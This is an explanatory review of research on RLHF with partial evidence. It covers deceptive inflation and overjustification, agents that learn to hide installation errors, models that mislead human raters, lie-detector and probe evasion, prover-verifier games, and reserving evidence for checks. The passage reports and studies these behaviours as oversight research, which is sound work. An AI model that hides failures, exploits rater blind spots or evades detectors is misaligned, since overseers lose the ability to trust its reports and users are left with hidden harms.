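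Approving fewer steps doesn't always mean less oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run without step-by-step approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind rather than discovered mistakes, but users are evidently reading the plans. With a plan, the user makes one decision about something they care about, instead of dozens about commands.

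*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and asking people only about risky ones. Most of the developers it covers found supervising agents demanding even when their overall workload fell.

Unlike these users, raters judge outputs as their job and have no project of their own to get back to. But they too may see long runs of good outputs, and a rater who has approved the last 50 may not check the next one carefully. Developers can measure this as Anthropic did, by planting outputs they know are wrong and checking whether raters catch fewer of them late in a shift.

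## Why a model trained on partial evidence learns to look good

A model can learn to exploit a gap in the evidence even when its raters are careful and honest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically when this happens under partial observability, where raters see only part of what happened.

RLHF works well in theory when raters see complete evidence. A learner can infer how much more people value one run than another from how often they choose it. With enough comparisons, it can recover the value of every run, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

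### What the rater sees and what the rater values

Lang and colleagues' account of partial evidence uses five terms:

- A state is everything about the situation at one moment, such as the files on a computer and any errors. A run is a sequence of states, written s.
- An observation, o, is what the rater sees of a run, such as a log. Different runs can produce the same observation.
- The belief B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to run s after seeing o.
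- The true return G(s) is how much the rater would value the run if they knew everything about it.
- The apparent return G_obs(s) is how much the rater values the run given what they saw.

The apparent return is an average over the runs that the rater thinks might have happened:

G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Raters can only use G_obs to choose between runs. Ordinary RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so it infers the values of G_obs and trains the agent to maximize average G_obs. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, has the same effect.

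### A failed installation and a silent log

In a simplified version of Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent tries to install a driver on someone's computer, and a rater reads the log. An untouched system is worth 0. A failed installation with a visible error is worth −1. If the agent hides the error, the failure is worth −2, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing.

A silent log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it hid a failure. If the rater believes with probability p that nothing was touched, a silent log is worth

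p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−2) = −2(1 − p)

Hiding the error looks better than showing it when −2(1 − p) > −1, or p > 0.5. At p = 0.8, the rater values the silent log at −0.4. If the log omits a failure, its true value is −2, so the rater's estimate is 1.6 too high.

Doing nothing would produce the same log, so it isn't yet clear why the agent would attempt the installation. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and each success is worth 2 and always appears in the log.

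| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater, at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.4 |
| Tries to install and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries to install and hides any error | 0 | 0.8 |

Ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better for the user. The rater's belief of 0.8 could have been accurate while the agent mostly left computers alone, but it becomes wrong as the agent learns to hide failures.

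Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Such a rater could give the right average score without looking at the log. Real raters might become more suspicious with experience, but only if they find out about some of the failures.

A more practical solution is to show the rater the state of the computer afterwards. The rater then sees the half-installed driver and values it at −2. Hiding errors now scores 0 on average and showing them scores 0.5, so training favors showing them.

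The rater still can't see everything. Suppose the agent got the installation to work by posting a settings file, with the user's password in it, on a public help forum. The computer looks the same as it would after a clean installation, so the rater gives both the same score. With a record of network traffic, the rater could tell them apart. A developer can find gaps in any proposed evidence by looking for two runs that look the same to the rater even though one is better than the other. The vault with the hacked camera is an extreme case, in which every sensor reading is the same.

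### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Raters can judge a run too high or too low. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it falls short. They then compare the behavior RLHF teaches with the behavior that is actually best.

In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than the best behavior would and raises the rater's average overestimate. Hiding the installation error is an example. The definition requires only that the rater hold a false belief that earns the agent a higher score, not that the agent intend to deceive.

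In overjustification, the agent reduces the rater's average underestimate but does worse in reality. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but instead spends the whole hour proving how much work got done. The adviser is better informed, but most of the hour would have been better spent on planning.

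Their other software example shows both problems. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install a package called NumPy. A successful installation is worth 5 to the user. Half of attempts fail, and a failure is worth −1 and always produces an error message. With normal settings, a success produces no message, so it looks the same as not trying. With a "verbose" setting, a success is worth only 4 because it produces a long log that the user doesn't want.

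The table follows from their formulas for two raters. After seeing a silent log, the trusting rater is 90% sure the agent installed NumPy, while the suspicious rater thinks there is a 10% chance.

| What the agent does | True average value | To the trusting rater | To the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to install with normal settings | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Tries to install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
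| Skips the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to skip the work and still get credit for it. The suspicious rater teaches it to produce needlessly long logs, which carries a real penalty of 0.5. Neither teaches it to use the normal settings, which are best. Lang and colleagues got both results in simulated training.

So telling raters to be more suspicious isn't a reliable solution, and it can backfire in the driver example too. Suppose an installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should leave the computer alone. To a rater who thinks a silent log has a 70% chance of concealing a failure, doing nothing looks worth −1.4, while trying and showing the error looks worth −0.7. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error is rated higher than a log that might conceal one.

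### Why at least one must appear

Lang and colleagues prove that when ordinary RLHF teaches the wrong behavior in this setting, the agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem has several conditions:

- A given state always produces the same observation.
- Raters choose according to the usual formula, using the apparent return.
- The learner has enough comparisons to infer the apparent return, and training finds the behavior that maximizes it.
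- The learned behavior isn't truly the best, and the best behavior doesn't tie with it in apparent return.

The proof is short. Write J for the average true return of a way of behaving, J_obs for its average apparent return, and E⁺ and E⁻ for its average overestimation and underestimation errors. For any behavior,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The learned behavior looks better than the best one but is really worse. Therefore

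[J_obs(learned) − J_obs(best)] + [J(best) − J(learned)] > 0

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

[E⁺(learned) − E⁺(best)] + [E⁻(best) − E⁻(learned)] > 0

At least one of these brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, the rater's overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the rater's underestimate has shrunk while the true return fell, which is overjustification.

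*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a minimum size for the rater's mistake. A worse behavior can look best only if it gains at least as much from the rater's mistake as it loses in true value. In the driver example at p = 0.8, hiding errors loses 0.5 in true value and gains 0.8 from the rater's mistake.

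The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, and it doesn't establish how often these failures happen or how bad they are. Partial evidence can also be harmless. If p were 0.3 in the original driver example, with half the installations succeeding, ordinary RLHF would correctly teach the agent to show its errors. Not every misleading result comes from a bad choice by the agent, either. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the agent learns to hide bad luck.

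*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that answer questions. An agent earns a reward when its answer matches what an evaluator believes is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the agent's best policy is to repeat them, even when it could give the true answer.

### Correcting for the rater's belief

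Raters can't always fix the problem by scoring differently. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe an agent repairing a program. The agent can leave the program alone, apply a bad patch that always goes in, or apply a good patch that occasionally fails to go in. The two patches look the same to the rater. If raters score a patched program higher, the agent applies the bad patch because it never fails to go in. If they score an unpatched program higher, the agent does nothing. Raters therefore can't make the good patch the agent's first choice, whatever scores they give.

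The learner could sometimes do better by taking the rater's belief into account. In the NumPy example, the trusting rater values a silent log at 4.5. Suppose the learner knows that this rater is 90% sure NumPy was installed, and knows from other logs that skipping it is worth 0. Then the learner can calculate that installing NumPy is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5, which is correct. The suspicious rater's score gives the same answer, since 0.5 / 0.1 is also 5.

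Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four settings, two from each software example. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behavior in all four, while the version that modeled the rater's belief found it in three. They consider one of the three successes lucky, because their theory predicted that the choices didn't contain enough information to guarantee success.

They call the missing information ambiguity. In the driver example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values each at 2. If the rater instead valued the hidden version at 12 and the open version at −8, the average would still be 2 and the rater would make the same choices. A learner that inferred 12 and −8 would teach the agent to hide errors, and more comparisons of the same kind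 would never correct it.

In general, a change G′ to the true return is undetectable if it could come from changing the rewards for individual states and, for every observation o,

sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0

When the only such change is zero, the rater's choices determine the true return up to a constant. This holds in the NumPy example but not in the driver example. When it doesn't hold, some of the return functions that remain possible can lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF would. Lang and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to mix cheap judgments from partial evidence with some expensive ones from full evidence. In the driver example, full evidence would let the rater score hidden and open successes separately.

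### Modeling what raters notice

Nobody reads a log and assigns a probability to every possible run of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The rater's score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over features of (how strongly the rater believes the feature is present) × (how much the rater values it)

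This covers a rater who sees everything but doesn't understand it, as well as one who lacks evidence. In one example, a rater sees several complete programs and overlooks a security flaw in one. If the rater never believes any of the programs has such a flaw, the scores are the same whether the rater hates security flaws or loves them, so the learner could end up rewarding the flaws.

Adding a program with a flaw the rater does recognize solves this. If a valid program scores 1 and a valid program with a recognized flaw scores −4, the flaw must be worth −5. The learner can now correct the earlier mistake by giving −4 to the program the rater approved, provided it can detect the flaw and knows that the rater missed it.

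The ambiguity disappears if the learner can build every combination of features that really occurs from combinations the rater sometimes believes are present. Raters can miss some flaws as long as they recognize each kind at least some of the time. A developer can include obvious examples of every known kind of flaw, but this doesn't help with flaws nobody has thought of.

Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for missing evidence. Lang and Forré describe a small version of the robot-hand problem, in which a hand should press a button and the rater, looking from below, can't see vertical positions. The learner can't rule out that the rater likes one arrangement and dislikes its mirror image, because the two preferences cancel out. If the developer tells the learner that orientation doesn't matter, the ambiguity disappears.

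Lang and Forré also prove that the learner doesn't need the exact belief model. A broader one is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from large AI models:

1. One model reads only what the rater saw and represents it roughly as the rater would understand it.
2. Software learns a simple scoring rule that predicts the rater's scores from that representation.
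3. A capable model reads the full record, and the same rule scores its representation.

The hard part is making the first model miss what the rater would miss. Lang and Forré suggest either prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model. They describe this as speculative and haven't tested it.

Developers could now test a simpler version of the proposal for cases where the rater's only problem is missing information. One model can then do both jobs, and the main change from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model learns to predict the rater's scores using only what the rater saw. In the driver example, an ordinary reward model could be given the command that hid the error along with the rater's approval, and learn to reward that command.

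### When a helpful assistant hides information

An agent may withhold evidence from a person without working against them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that shares the person's goals but has to learn what they are. They define observation interference as taking an action that gives the person strictly less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. They find three reasons even a perfectly aligned assistant might do this.

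An assistant might hide information to tell the user something. Suppose it has tested two programs, can't talk to the user, and controls only whether each program's description appears. If the assistant and the user both understand that a missing description means the program failed, hiding a description can be more useful than showing it.

An assistant can also hide information to learn what a person wants. If a user always picks the cheapest program, their choices don't show which features they like, but those choices might show this if the assistant hid the prices. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant loses this reason to hide information if the person can communicate their preferences, or if they play optimally instead of choosing only for immediate reward.

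The third reason is that people make mistakes. If someone makes worse choices with complete information, an assistant may leave some of it out to make the decision easier. This resembles the argument for showing raters a short selection of evidence, except that here the agent makes the selection.

Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. They will be less certain, but not systematically wrong. Raters rarely know an agent's policy that well, and training keeps changing it. When an error message is missing, a rater can't tell whether the agent was being considerate or hiding a failure, which is another reason not to let the agent choose the evidence.

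### Unknown beliefs and inconsistent choices

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the learner knows what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the errors must be depends on the case. Suppose the suspicious NumPy rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log means success, but the learner assumes 10%. The rater values the log at 1, so the learner calculates 1 / 0.1 = 10, twice the true value of 5. If a trusting rater's belief is 90% and the learner assumes 80%, the learner calculates about 5.6.

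Errors can also enter earlier, in the learner's model of how the world changes. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyzes the case where this model is slightly wrong. The mistake distorts the beliefs the learner calculates, and those beliefs then distort the reward it infers.

The learner can't easily work out what a rater believes happened from the rater's choices alone. A rater who values a silent log at 0.5 might think there is a 10% chance of something worth 5, or a 50% chance of something worth 1. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't infer both how people choose and what they value without further assumptions. Developers could ask raters what they think happened as well as which run they prefer, although the answers may be unreliable.

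Raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the future. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds in a human study that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the agent is. A rater might prefer a short but risky path because they assume the trained agent will handle it perfectly. If it can't, preferring the longer path would have led to better behavior. Liang and colleagues, who trained the shopping chatbot on simulated hindsight, likewise distinguish their problem from partial observability, since a rater can know everything that has happened so far and still misjudge its consequences.

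The theory also assumes that raters choose consistently, apart from random errors. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, note that feedback is often noisy, inconsistent or biased, especially on complex answers. Lang and colleagues accept that their model of how raters choose is unrealistic but call it optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. That is a reasonable defense of their warning about ordinary RLHF, but not of the proposed correction. If a rater simply likes long logs and the learner infers that the rater distrusts short ones, the learner will correct for a belief the rater doesn't have.

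### Penalizing what the rater can't see

Li and colleagues object that belief models require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't practical for open-ended tasks. They leave the rater's score as it is and add a penalty. A monitor model reads the agent's full record and reports any deception, and a separate verifier checks the report against the record. The agent's payoff is

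apparent reward − λ × verifier's score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The verifier's score is c if the monitor correctly exposes deception, 0 if it correctly reports none, and −c if it is wrong. The monitor earns this score, so false accusations cost it.

In the driver example at p = 0.8, hiding errors looks better than showing them by 0.3 on average. Half of the installations fail, so if the monitor caught every hidden failure, a penalty of more than 0.6 for each would outweigh that advantage. Each failure the monitor missed would raise the agent's payoff by as much as each one it caught would lower it. The penalty would therefore have to exceed 1.2 if the monitor caught three-quarters of the hidden failures, and no penalty would be large enough if it caught only half.

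Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor reports accurately and the agent doesn't deceive once each has adopted its best strategy. This also holds if the verifier makes some mistakes. With a perfect verifier, a correct report scores at least c more than an incorrect one, so it still scores highest if the verifier's average error is always less than c/2. The penalty must then be large enough to allow for the errors.

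Unlike the correction for beliefs, this method doesn't require knowing what the rater thinks. Li and colleagues report that it reduced deception in training experiments with small language models. But it assumes that the monitor and verifier see the full record. If the record omits the agent's post to the help forum, they can't penalize the agent for publishing the password.

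## Whether richer evidence removes blind spots or moves them

In the earlier example of an agent installing a driver, each new kind of evidence showed the rater something they had missed, but none showed everything. Developers can keep adding evidence, but people disagree about how this will affect training.

Optimists expect each new source of evidence to make cheating harder without making honest work harder. Eventually, they think, honest work becomes the easiest way to score well, and the remaining gaps do little harm. Pessimists expect the model to learn any shortcut that the evidence still misses and that scores better than honest work, so the errors that remain will be the ones raters are least able to see.

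To test these predictions, researchers have to train a model on raters' verdicts, or on an imitation of them, and then measure its real performance another way. Few studies have done this, and most of those simulated the raters.

### More convincing but no more accurate

In the best-known experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the outputs from before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024).

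In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten university students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run the program and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had written each output.

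The researchers trained the models without using these raters' verdicts. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on the same kind of task and the other on votes from a public chatbot arena. For programming, they imitated raters by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

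| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same kind of task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a chatbot arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. The paper's summary says false acceptance rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. Those figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%. This fits the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe.

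Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. On the reading task, raters used their full three minutes for both the original model and the trained one. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the examples that Wen and colleagues describe, wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of a rater's tests, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. Being able to run the programs helped raters little, because the model had trained on the same kind of simple tests they relied on.

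Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and people accepted their mistakes as correct far less often. This supports the optimists, although a developer who could measure true correctness wouldn't need raters.

### A reward model without the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument without the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in roughly 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter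 about 98% of the time.

They then reran the version that used arena votes with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and this time they gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Training raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They explained that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They also argued that many companies cut long inputs because they can't afford the computing power to train on them. Some rating work has such limits, but the raters in their study had the passage. According to the critics, the paper never mentioned that the reward model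 lacked it.

The rerun is useful evidence about blind spots because training produced more right answers when the passage was included, whereas it had made wrong answers more convincing when the passage was missing. The shopping chatbots also became more useful when hindsight feedback gave their simulated raters more information. But Chandna and colleagues gave the passage to the model as well as to its judge, so we can't attribute the improvement to better judging alone. They also didn't repeat the test with human raters, so the remaining mistakes could still have been unusually convincing.

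The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect.

### Adding a lie detector to the labels

Developers can also give raters evidence from inside the model. The lie detectors in this research are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a response is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a detector influences the labels that a model trains on. They assumed that cheap labelers prefer a convincing lie to the truth and that expensive labelers can recognize lies. The method works like this:

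1. Expensive labelers mark a small share of the data, usually 5%, as truthful or deceptive, and the detector learns from these labels.
2. The detector screens the rest. An expensive labeler reviews the responses it flags, and a cheap labeler judges the others.
3. The language model trains on the resulting preferences.

A formula simulated all of the labelers' choices, giving the truth a score of 1, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. The dataset has about 65,000 examples. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks the AI whether anything unusual has happened.

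If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

When t is more than one third, a model that lies at random earns less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth. But a model that learns to tell only the lies that the detector misses earns 2, even if there are few such lies. So whether the optimists or the pessimists are right depends on whether the model can find those lies.

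Models that trained by trying out their own responses did find the detector's blind spots. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of their responses became deceptive, even though lying at random would have scored badly. With better detectors, the models became mostly honest. The table shows three of the trained models.

| How the model trained | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Deceptive responses after training |
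|---|---|---|
| Trying out its own responses | 57% | 93% |
| Trying out its own responses | 95% | 8% |
| Learning from a fixed set of response pairs | 82% | 15% |

Even with the best detectors, an undetected lie earned the highest score. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the models stayed honest because the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to favor them. That isn't very reassuring, because a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate.

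Two other conditions favored honesty. Models that learned from fixed pairs had less opportunity to discover what the detector missed, and their deception rates stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also helped, because that model was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, increasing the penalty brought deception close to zero. But a model that explores less and changes less also has less chance to learn useful behavior.

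In this dataset, raising the share of lies that the detector caught from about 68% to 91% meant that it flagged only 1% of truthful responses, up from 0.1%.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, again with simulated labelers. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from the smallest model and 14% from the largest. The opposite result was possible, because a larger reward model might be better at learning which lies go undetected, which would make the method more dangerous as models grow.

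With weaker detectors, larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly, but larger language models were also less deceptive before this stage of training, which more than made up for it. The overall trend was clear only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The researchers also kept every model fairly close to its starting point, so more aggressive training might give worse results. One undetected lie in every seven responses is also still a high rate.

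Hollinsworth and colleagues found that after training the detector, developers could drop the expensive labelers and reject every response the detector flagged. Deception was about as common as before.

The method worked much worse when the detector was trained on different data. In one family of models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful responses. In another test, a detector trained on other models' responses flagged more than half of the truthful ones. This is a serious practical problem because developers most need a detector for questions where nobody knows the truth, and they can't easily collect labeled examples for those questions.

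A detector may also miss errors that aren't lies. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately built to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. One possible explanation is that their model had no internal sign that its wrong outputs were wrong.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses detectors directly as the training signal, without labelers. Models trained against fixed detectors learned to satisfy them while keeping the unwanted behavior. Updating the detectors as the model changed made harmful answers less common and improved honesty. A newly trained detector could still recognize harmful and dishonest responses afterwards, so training hadn't removed the signs that detectors rely on.

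That is encouraging for the optimists, but the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the detector sometimes gave good scores to behavior a person wouldn't want. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas instead of refusing. Visible reasoning carries a similar risk, because penalizing a model for the bad plans it writes down can teach it to hide them.

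### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

Another approach is to train the model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Each round of training has two stages:

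1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds that the prover wrote to fool it.
2. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The sneaky prover deliberately searches for the verifier's blind spots, which is what the pessimists fear, so that the next round can close them. In later rounds, the prover needed more training to find a wrong solution that fooled the verifier.

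To test whether this also helped people, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's, and some solutions from late in training were almost unreadable. With prover-verifier training, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful solutions rose over the rounds until it matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions, and by then the prover was much better at math.

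In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws grew subtler with each round. If the result is right, the training made good solutions easier to recognize and bad ones harder to catch. A developer would release only the helpful role, but the model would also have learned to write convincing wrong solutions.

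The method also reduced accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original method solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator. Their version of the original method scored only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

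Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translation is also a post-hoc explanation, so it might help a rater check the answer but wouldn't be a reliable record of how the solver reached it. Both methods require training on problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that trained solvers will also write checkable solutions to problems without known answers, where human raters matter most, but they haven't tested this.

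### Keeping some evidence for checking

Evidence becomes less useful for testing a model once the model has trained on it. A high score might mean that the model behaves well, or only that it has learned to look good on that evidence. Some researchers therefore propose keeping part of the evidence out of training and using it only to check the finished model.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the case with a hypothetical developer whose training methods produce an aligned model only 10% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, but a small change can make any failing model pass.

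Suppose the developer trains 100 models without using the test, and 10 of them are aligned. Of those 10, 9 pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned models, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalizes models for failing the test during training, the training will probably make only the small change that misaligned models need to pass. Nearly every model then passes, and a passing model's chance of being aligned falls to about 10%.

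Just 18 of the 100 models pass the test, so a developer who used it only as a check would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes, and discard the rest. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned to 90%, but the developer would then need to train about 11 models for each one that passed both.

The example uses favorable numbers. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, passing would raise the chance of alignment only to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If alignment is hard, most methods may fail for the same reason, and the developer could keep discarding models without ever getting a good one. Repeated checking also weakens the test, because developers use the results to choose what to try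 next, though it does so much more slowly than training the model on the test directly.

Reserving evidence for a final check also means the developer can't use it in training. If the developer in the driver example had reserved the computer's final state, the agent would have learned to hide its errors, and the developer would have found out only after training.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that no single rule fits every signal. Ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and some are more useful in training while others are more useful when kept out of it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* similarly suggests that training on monitors may be safe if they are strong and varied enough. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used for labeling. In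 a 2026 study of failures such as deception and reward hacking, Anthropic used some benchmarks to improve its methods and held others out.

A developer could do the same with human raters. Most raters might see the final state and the test results, and the developer would use their verdicts to train the model. A smaller group could also see network logs, or have hours instead of minutes to review each case, and the developer would use their verdicts only as a check, never to train the reward model. The agent would have to be unable to alter the logs, since measurement tampering could corrupt the check as easily as the training.

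The reserved evidence also has to cover errors that the training evidence misses. The tests that Wen's raters wrote were new to the model, but they were too similar to its training tests to expose its mistakes. The researchers could measure how often the model's programs fooled people only because they had an average of 34 tests per problem and had used just two of them in training.
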